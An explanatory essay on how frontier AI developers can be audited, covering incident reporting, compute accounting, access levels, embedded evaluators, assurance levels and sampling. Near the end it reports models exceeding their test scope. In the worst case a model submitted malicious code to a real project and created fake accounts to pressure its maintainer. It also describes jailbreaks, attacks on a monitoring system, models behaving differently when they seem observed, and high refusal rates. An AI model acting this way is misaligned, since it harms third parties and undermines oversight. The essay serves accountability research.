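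An audit should examine exceptions as closely as approvals. Any large organisation will sometimes have to depart from its own procedures, and a good record of an exception identifies the rule, who waived it, why, and for how long. If a company has no recorded exceptions for a year, it may have followed every rule, or managers may have granted waivers in meetings without writing them down.

To check whether a company reported its incidents, the auditor has to start from records such as security alerts, engineers' messages and customer complaints, and check whether the company reported each serious case. An auditor who started from the reports would miss any incident left out of them. A serious incident can go unreported because someone filed it under "testing problem", or because nobody at the company noticed it.

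A developer's statement can also be true and tell the public very little. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the July attack, and according to IFP, New York's similar RAISE Act would not have either. The auditor therefore needs a definition of an incident that doesn't come from the company or simply copy the statute. A federal bill introduced that same month, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether internal use was involved. With a deadline that short, the auditor would also have to establish when the company first knew of an incident.

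### Whether a promised pause is real

A developer can pause one activity while continuing another that matters more. To judge a pause, the auditor needs to know how chip use was divided among initial training, later training, experiments and serving customers, both before and after the pause began. If a training run was going to use 60% of the company's chips, the records should show those chips idle or assigned to another named task. The auditor also needs the schedule from before the announcement, because a developer gives up little by pausing a run that a delivery problem had already delayed.

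Anthropic's announcement in November 2026, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), is a good test case. The company was delaying the initial training of its next model by six weeks while its other research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effect using a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research. If it kept that up throughout the period of fastest progress, the simulation predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and become able to do nearly all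 office work about four weeks later than it otherwise would.

These figures come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap between six weeks and a few days is still a useful warning. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the company had delayed the run by six weeks, and the public could easily conclude that dangerous AI was six weeks further off. To be useful, the auditor would have to report what stopped, what continued, and how much computing power went to each.

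### The completeness problem

Any of these claims can turn out to be false because of something the auditor never saw, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying of the company's own risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Longer reports would not have solved this, because no number of documents can prove that a company has no other powerful models, even though a single document can disprove it.

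A partial solution is to account for all of some resource that the hidden activity must have used. This is why chips get so much attention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which Brundage co-wrote, compares them with the alternatives. Electricity has too many other uses for anyone to trace it all to AI, while data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to overlook. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which have few other uses.

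Chips don't help auditors detect small actions that have large consequences. Switching off a safety feature takes almost no computing power, and Brundage and colleagues point out that someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors need people to tell them about such actions, so Brundage and colleagues favour rewarding employees who disclose something the auditors were not told. They also want auditors to treat an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the company, as financial auditors already do.

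Random checks also help. Suppose a company made 1,000 changes to its safeguards in a year, and ten of them skipped a required approval. An auditor who examines 50 changes at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. With 200 changes, the chance rises to about 89%. But if the company never logged those ten changes, the auditor could miss them even after reading the entire log.

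An honest auditor can therefore give only limited assurance, such as "We found no sign of an undeclared training run above this size on the chips we know about," because evidence can't establish that the company is hiding nothing.

### Technical checks and how ready they are

Several proposals would replace some of this trust with measurements. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts: confirming that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A cheater has to get past only one of these checks, so the arrangement is about as strong as the weakest one.

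*Hardware attestation* lets an outsider check what software a chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses that key to sign a statement identifying its software. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, Nvidia's H100 chips already have this feature, and cloud providers use it to reassure customers. But the feature was built to resist far less capable opponents than a government that has the chip in hand and wants to break its security. The survey describes the gap between today's commercial version and one fit for a treaty as "substantial" but narrowing. Each side would also have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a secret weakness to benefit the other.

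With *proof of training*, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. A verifier repeats the training for a few of those intervals and checks that the results match the saved copies. Ideally, inventing a consistent false history would take too many resources to be worthwhile. The survey says the method still needs research and development. Baker and colleagues list some of the missing pieces, including ways to recognise data or code designed to fool the rerun, and computers that both sides trust to perform it.

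*Tamper-evident logs* make it hard to change past records without being detected. In a common design, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the company sends the auditor the latest fingerprint every day, it also can't replace the whole chain unnoticed. This is simple enough for one database, but Brundage and colleagues want such logs across a developer's entire infrastructure, running on software that has been mathematically proved correct. They include this in a level of audit that they considered infeasible in January 2026. Even a perfect log wouldn't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

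*Physical inspection* needs the least new technology. Inspectors can visit at short notice, count the chips, compare serial numbers with purchase records, and take a few chips apart to look for tampering. But they can't see what a chip is computing, so researchers have been trying to infer that from how much electricity the chip uses.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most encouraging result so far. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip answered requests or sat idle, the two permitted activities. A program learned those patterns and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the permitted activities, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The program had been given no examples of training, so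 the result didn't depend on guessing how a cheat would behave.

The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody was trying to defeat the sensor. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that some faults in that recording set off constant alarms, which a verifier would notice, while others kept the alarm from sounding when it should. Running known training to see whether the alarm sounds would expose several faults of the second kind, but not all.

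IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work in the field, even on an optimistic count, and says that most of the promising methods have not become working prototypes. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. However, they think a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers have made much more progress.

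### Why rival states would need them

Most of this technology is optional for an audit inside one country, because a government can demand documents, question staff under oath and prosecute people who lie. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules today, but no court has those powers over both the United States and China.

Rivals that cannot check on each other have a good reason not to pause first. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, the American vice-president, JD Vance, responded, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring data centres, quotes the remark to explain why the field exists. Baker and colleagues make the same point about states in general, and add that rivals have cooperated before when the danger was great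 enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. IFP thinks a reliable deal signed today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Better technology would allow a narrower agreement that restricts only the most dangerous work.

States also have to worry about undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. Satellites can reliably spot facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, 10,000 chips would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could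 therefore take less than a year to train a model that the law treats as frontier AI.

New chips are easier to track than those already in use, because one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them and another, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced designs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners, and the number with no known owner is between hundreds of thousands and millions.

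## What auditors need to see, and how secrets are protected

The evidence that helps an auditor most is often as useful to a thief or a competitor. Test results that expose a gap in a model's safeguards also show how to bypass them, and the records that explain why a company released a model may reveal how it trained the model. Developers and auditors therefore have to agree on what the auditor sees and what happens to that information afterwards.

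### Access to the model

An auditor with *black-box access* sends requests to a model and reads its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. *Grey-box access* adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. With *white-box access*, the auditor can inspect everything inside the model and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access because it can reveal dangerous abilities and weaknesses that testers miss from the outside.

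Black-box tests are a poor way to prove that a model won't do something harmful. If a model has a 0.5% chance of complying with a dangerous request, an auditor who sends that request 100 times will get 100 refusals about 61% of the time, yet a million such requests would produce about 5,000 harmful answers. An auditor with grey-box access can read the model's probabilities directly and see a small but real chance of a reply that begins "Sure, here's how".

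The auditor can't tell from those probabilities whether a model that fails a test lacks the ability or is concealing it. Suppose a model fails to write working code to break into a certain kind of server. Its training may have removed the ability, or only taught the model not to display it. With white-box access, the auditor can train the model a little further on similar exercises. If it succeeds after a few dozen examples, it almost certainly had most of the ability already. An easier option is to borrow a version without safeguards, which requires only black-box access, but the auditor has to trust that this version is as capable as the one on sale.

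Even white-box access typically excludes the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), so the auditor may be unable to find out whether the model was trained on the test questions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines white-box access to include training data. Because definitions differ, a contract that promises "white-box access" should list what the auditor will get.

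Auditors still need the simplest tests even when they have more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because testing a system's outputs shows how it actually behaves. An auditor who studied only the weights and training records might miss what the finished product does when a customer uses it.

At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had little more than this minimum and little time to use it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who gets a strange result near the end of such a short period doesn't have time to design, debug and run a new test.

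Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each defined by the depth of access, the information provided and the time allowed. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might suit a minor update. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, might suit a model far more capable than its predecessor. They want the levels to help define the "appropriate" access for outside evaluators that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires but doesn't define.

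Some evaluators soon got more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also gave METR confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

### Access to records and people

Auditors need internal records and conversations with staff to check release decisions or incidents, because access to the model doesn't help with these. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff, and to get more access when the audit is broader or has to provide more confidence.

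Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is no more useful than giving them nothing, because "they can't get anything done". AI can now search a million documents overnight, so this is an exaggeration, but a search only finds what somebody wrote down. A release checklist might record every safety test as complete, while the engineer who ran the tests remembers that half of them crashed and a manager said to count them as passes. The engineer is more likely to mention this if the auditor chose whom to interview and the manager isn't in the room.

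Incident logs are hard for auditors to interpret without talking to the developer's staff. An entry reading "environment reset after unexpected outbound traffic" might describe a routine fault or a model trying to reach the internet, and the person who wrote it probably knows which.

Interviews reach only the people the auditor thinks to ask. A confidential channel lets any employee contact the auditor without going through a manager. The auditor can protect the employee by treating the message as a lead and requesting the relevant records as part of a larger batch, so that the company can't tell what prompted the request. The company also has to agree in advance that using the channel doesn't break its confidentiality rules, because otherwise the employees with the most to report would take the biggest risk.

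### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, supports outside assessment but sees it as a complement to a company's own work. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes. The Forum warns that assessors may be unable to reproduce a company's tests exactly if sharing the methods would reveal sensitive information, or if the tests depend on intellectual property or infrastructure that the company can't share securely. It also notes that assessments take time and computing power, and that few organisations can do them securely.

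Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. A training method may have been very expensive to discover yet simple enough to explain in one sentence, and an auditor who learns it will still know it when working for a rival. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who serve several companies could pass on such knowledge unintentionally. Even grey-box access can leak secrets, because researchers have shown that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and design.

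Hurel and colleagues identified seven security risks with the help of 39 experts, in a project that Google supported. The risks include model theft, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Some of what an auditor learns is also hazardous in itself. For example, someone who tests a filter against questions about weapons ends up with a list of the questions that got through. Incident logs also raise privacy problems, since they may contain conversations in which customers described an illness or pasted in their employer's contracts.

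Attackers also target evaluators, and one that holds four developers' secrets is a more valuable target than one that holds a single developer's. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

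These reasons justify controlling how auditors handle information, but most of them do little to justify withholding it. An auditor can study a model's weights without taking a copy, and can read an incident log with the customers' names removed. Trade secrets are harder because the secret is sometimes the safety evidence itself. For example, every competitor would want to know how much a company's AI speeds up the company's research, but this is also among the best indications of how soon the company might build something dangerous.

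### Ways of protecting secrets

The simplest protection is *on-site review*, in which auditors read documents at the company, on its computers, and leave without copies. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers on controlled terms. But on-site review makes it harder for auditors to use their own tools or ask a colleague who isn't there for a second opinion.

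Two rivals that plan to merge can't simply exchange price lists, so a separate group, called a *clean team*, examines both sides' figures and passes on only its conclusions. METR uses a similar separation among its own staff. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's list of easy mistakes includes telling someone that it *doesn't* have access to a model, because staying silent about the next model would then reveal that it has access to that one.

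A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and only the agreed results come out. This keeps the weights secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the developer, who therefore can't train a model on them. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves, for instance, require everyone to be online at the same time. A more practical option is an interface that lets auditors run certain grey-box and white-box analyses on the developer's machines. This protects the weights, but the developer may be able to see the tests.

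Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system analyse material too sensitive to share and summarise it for the auditor. The auditor would then have to trust the AI system, and whoever set it up, not to leave anything out.

All these methods control what the auditor can see or take away. Redaction usually determines what the public can read, ideally with an *attestation*, in which an auditor who has read the complete document states whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that someone with power over the company can act on what the public can't read.

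An attestation covers less than it may seem to. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it read unredacted material and asked the company to complete a checklist confirming assumptions the argument depended on, but it couldn't publish the answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerned a later Anthropic report that relied heavily on unpublished tests and an internal survey. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. A company can redact less by leaving sensitive evidence out of a document, and METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

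### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should accept a team of them. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He immediately committed Anthropic to this and called on governments to require it of other companies. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority, Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

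The evaluators were to get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, within a week. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model being developed, follow decisions about it and speak directly to employees. A developer should find it much harder to mislead evaluators with tidied-up records if they were there when the decisions were made. Anthropic also conceded that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

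In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

In November, Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the work with embedded evaluators had begun. He also made embedded evaluators one of five principles for future legislation. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time.

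Chiodo called the original plan "extremely naive". He told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will make friends and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also objected to the redactions. Chiodo said a company whose first proposal reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", even though Amodei has promised not to suppress bad news.

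The best evidence on both objections is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access. It is mildly reassuring about capture because its findings were awkward for the company. ABC News summarised them in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, despite its chief executive's calls to slow down. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But three weeks is too short for evaluators to become friends with the company's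 staff, so this is weak evidence about what embedded evaluators will write after two years.

The assessment gives more support to the objection about redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement where they most needed to check it.

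*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what a reader of Anthropic's August risk report could have missed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close to two that estimate was, or how unsure the company was about it.

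Amodei's promise not to redact unfavourable findings is hard to enforce when the findings are also proprietary. Figures on how fast AI is accelerating a company's research, for example, are proprietary and may also be embarrassing. If Anthropic removes them, outsiders can't tell which was the reason. Somebody independent of both Anthropic and METR could read the deleted passages and decide whether the deletions were justified. Without such a check, Amodei's exceptions for sensitive and proprietary information would be of little use to the public.

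*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) partly answers the worry about capture. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge their work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this in its August report on the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, although it didn't publish its prompts or code. This is a good answer as long as the company allows the evidence to be published. Cotra accepted that redactions would make perfect transparency impossible, but wrote in September, before Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence.

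The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the review was fairly light and based on a single internal report, so the reviewers had much less to reveal than METR's embedded team.

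Embedded evaluators may also see unusual behaviour from the models. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found in August that models tended to answer more cautiously when told that the user worked at an AI company, Krywko reports. The effect was small on average, but an evaluator with a company laptop and account looks a lot like an employee, so some of the testing should still come from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

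### Access that depends on goodwill

The four companies in METR's spring pilot could not veto its report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this in the report only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that needing good relationships with the companies influenced its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing these limits, but the report does not show which company was the most careless.

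Staff can be in a weak position too. Suppose a safety researcher tells an evaluator that a test was cut short, and the company then fires the researcher, saying the researcher had mishandled confidential information. The researcher replies that talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

To judge who is right, outsiders would need to see what the researcher shared and what the company's rules allowed. In both versions the company wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Other employees who don't know exactly what they can share may decide it is safest to give evaluators short answers.

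Companies sometimes let outsiders test their systems thoroughly. METR's *Updates* list a report from 22 October in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A written access agreement could list the subjects that a company's staff may discuss with an evaluator, protect staff who discuss them in good faith, and send disputes to someone the company doesn't employ.

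## How much confidence an audit can give

An audit's *assurance level* is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the evidence the auditor gathered and the assumptions left untested. Accountants have long used two levels, neither of which is a guarantee. An accountant giving *limited assurance* mainly asks questions and compares figures, then reports that nothing looked wrong. An accountant giving *reasonable assurance* collects enough direct evidence to state that the accounts are right in every important respect. For example, the accountant might ask the bank to confirm a balance instead of trusting the company's spreadsheet.

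The difference shows in the wording. "We saw no sign that the company skipped a required test" is a limited conclusion, and an auditor who barely looked could write it truthfully. "The company ran every required test" claims much more. A high level of assurance doesn't mean that the company did well. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

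How much confidence an audit can give depends heavily on whether the auditor is looking for error or fraud. An error is an unintentional misstatement, such as a test log filed under the wrong model. Anyone who compares the log with the published summary can see that they disagree. Fraud is intentional, so a manager who hides a bad result will probably change the log to match the summary. To catch that manager, an auditor needs evidence the manager doesn't control, such as a backup copy or a colleague willing to talk.

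### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The lower two can find errors but are unlikely to find fraud, which the upper two are designed to catch. Each level gives auditors all the access they get at the levels below it.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
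| Access | Black-box access to versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; decision and incident records; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; all relevant staff, decisions and safety messages | Tamper-evident logs across the company; short-notice site inspections |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some attempts to break safeguards; reading documents | Rerunning a sample of the company's tests; matching the live model to the tested one; comparing policy with practice | Automated monitoring of models and chips; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the monitoring itself |
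| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Most concealment; large undeclared training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment; undeclared systems; abilities that take skill to draw out | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised chips | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
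| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as having "very high uncertainty". The figure for AAL-4 looks low for an arrangement with several independent teams, surprise inspections and round-the-clock monitoring. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet, so the figure can hardly be more than a guess.

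The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It acknowledges that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other fields, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, but includes the level because it is still better than a company assessing itself. Including it seems fair as long as nobody describes the result simply as "audited".

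The right assurance level depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do and how much the company would gain by cheating. A hospital choosing software to summarise patients' notes might reasonably accept AAL-2. Two rival governments that each suspect the other of secretly training a more dangerous model would need something like AAL-4.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer says it followed its release rules when it launched a new model. The rules require a set of tests, working filters, and approval from a safety committee before launch.

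At AAL-1, the auditor reads the rules and the completed checklist, asks a senior employee how approvals work, and runs some tests through the public interface. The auditor will notice a blank where the biology test should be, but probably won't notice if someone filled in the whole checklist the day after the launch. The auditor can therefore conclude, at most, that the documents describe a release that followed the rules.

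At AAL-2, the auditor gets the decision records and interviews people from several departments. The interviews can contradict the records. For example, an approval may be dated Monday, the day before the launch, but an engineer mentions that the committee didn't meet until Thursday. The auditor also repeats some of the tests and checks that the model on sale is the one the company tested. If everything matches, the auditor can state that the company followed its rules for this release. That statement wouldn't cover another model that the company started using internally the same week, and it could be wrong if the committee members had agreed on a false story.

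An auditor at AAL-3 reads the committee's messages during the meeting, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the decision afterward. Its conclusion can cover every major release, including internal ones. A very determined company could still deceive the auditor by interfering with the monitoring, for example by holding the real discussion on private phones and staging a harmless one on the company's system.

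At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company is trying to hide breaches. Separate audit teams compare their findings, inspectors arrive with little warning, and employees get a reward for revealing concealment, such as the use of private phones. The auditor could then conclude that the company followed its rules, because these measures would probably have exposed a breach even if the company had tried hard to hide it. Some risk remains that the company has found a way to hide a breach that nobody anticipated.

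### What a sample can show

Below AAL-3, an auditor can't read everything and has to examine a sample. If a fraction *p* of a company's decisions broke its rules, and the auditor examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of decisions broke the rules, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one breach. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

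An auditor needs a larger sample to find rarer breaches. If 1% of decisions broke the rules, the auditor needs 299 random files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. By the same formula, an auditor who finds no breaches in 20 random files can say with 95% confidence only that the breach rate is below about 14%.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach in the sample. If the auditor spots only half of them, perhaps because a backdated approval looks like a real one, the chance of finding at least one breach in 59 files falls from 95% to about 78%, and the auditor needs 119 files to get back to 95%.

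All of this fails if the company chooses the files. Suppose it made 400 decisions, of which 20 broke the rules. A dishonest company can hand over the files for 59 of the 380 clean decisions, and the auditor will have no chance of finding a breach. The same is true if the auditor asks for any number of files up to 380.

An honest company can bias the sample too. If the auditor asks for some typical decisions, busy staff will tend to send the ones with complete paperwork, and people who complete their paperwork probably follow the rules more often. Suppose 5% of all the company's decisions contain a breach, but only 0.5% of those with complete paperwork do. An auditor who checks 59 decisions with complete paperwork then has a 26% chance of finding a breach. The auditor should therefore get the full list of decisions and choose from it with a random number generator.

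The list itself can be incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

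Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An outsider's request for records had exposed the gap in its earlier, much less thorough search. An outside auditor would still want to check some of the 9.2 million without Claude, because Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models.

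Sampling suits decisions a company makes in large numbers, such as changes to filters or exceptions to security rules. A developer releases only a handful of major models a year, so an auditor checking the release rules should examine every release.

### What outside reviewers have done so far

Most outside tests before a release fit AAL-1. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an interface. The model completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested could complete, and METR had too few harder tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

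METR relied on Anthropic even more when it reviewed Mythos 5.1 in September. METR had ten business days of access and ran a few tests, but its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee (METR 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An outsider with so little time can do much more by reading the company's results than by starting from scratch, but its conclusion is then only as reliable as those results.

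Government institutes have tested more systems than anyone else outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 frontier systems over two years. The institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but this became harder. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Several hours is still not long for a well-funded attacker. Companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

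In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with other tricks could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Tests like this are good at finding specific faults, but they reveal little about how the company decides what to release.

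OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they avoided many mistakes but were less helpful. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests than its own models did. When the companies published the results, OpenAI pointed to improvements in the newly released GPT-5, but it had been developing that model anyway. Rivals have the skill to test each other and good reason to look for faults, but neither company examined how the other ran its business.

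In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

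Nine in 43 runs is about 21%, which is not rare, but a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In response to the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests in real time. It had resumed most of its testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

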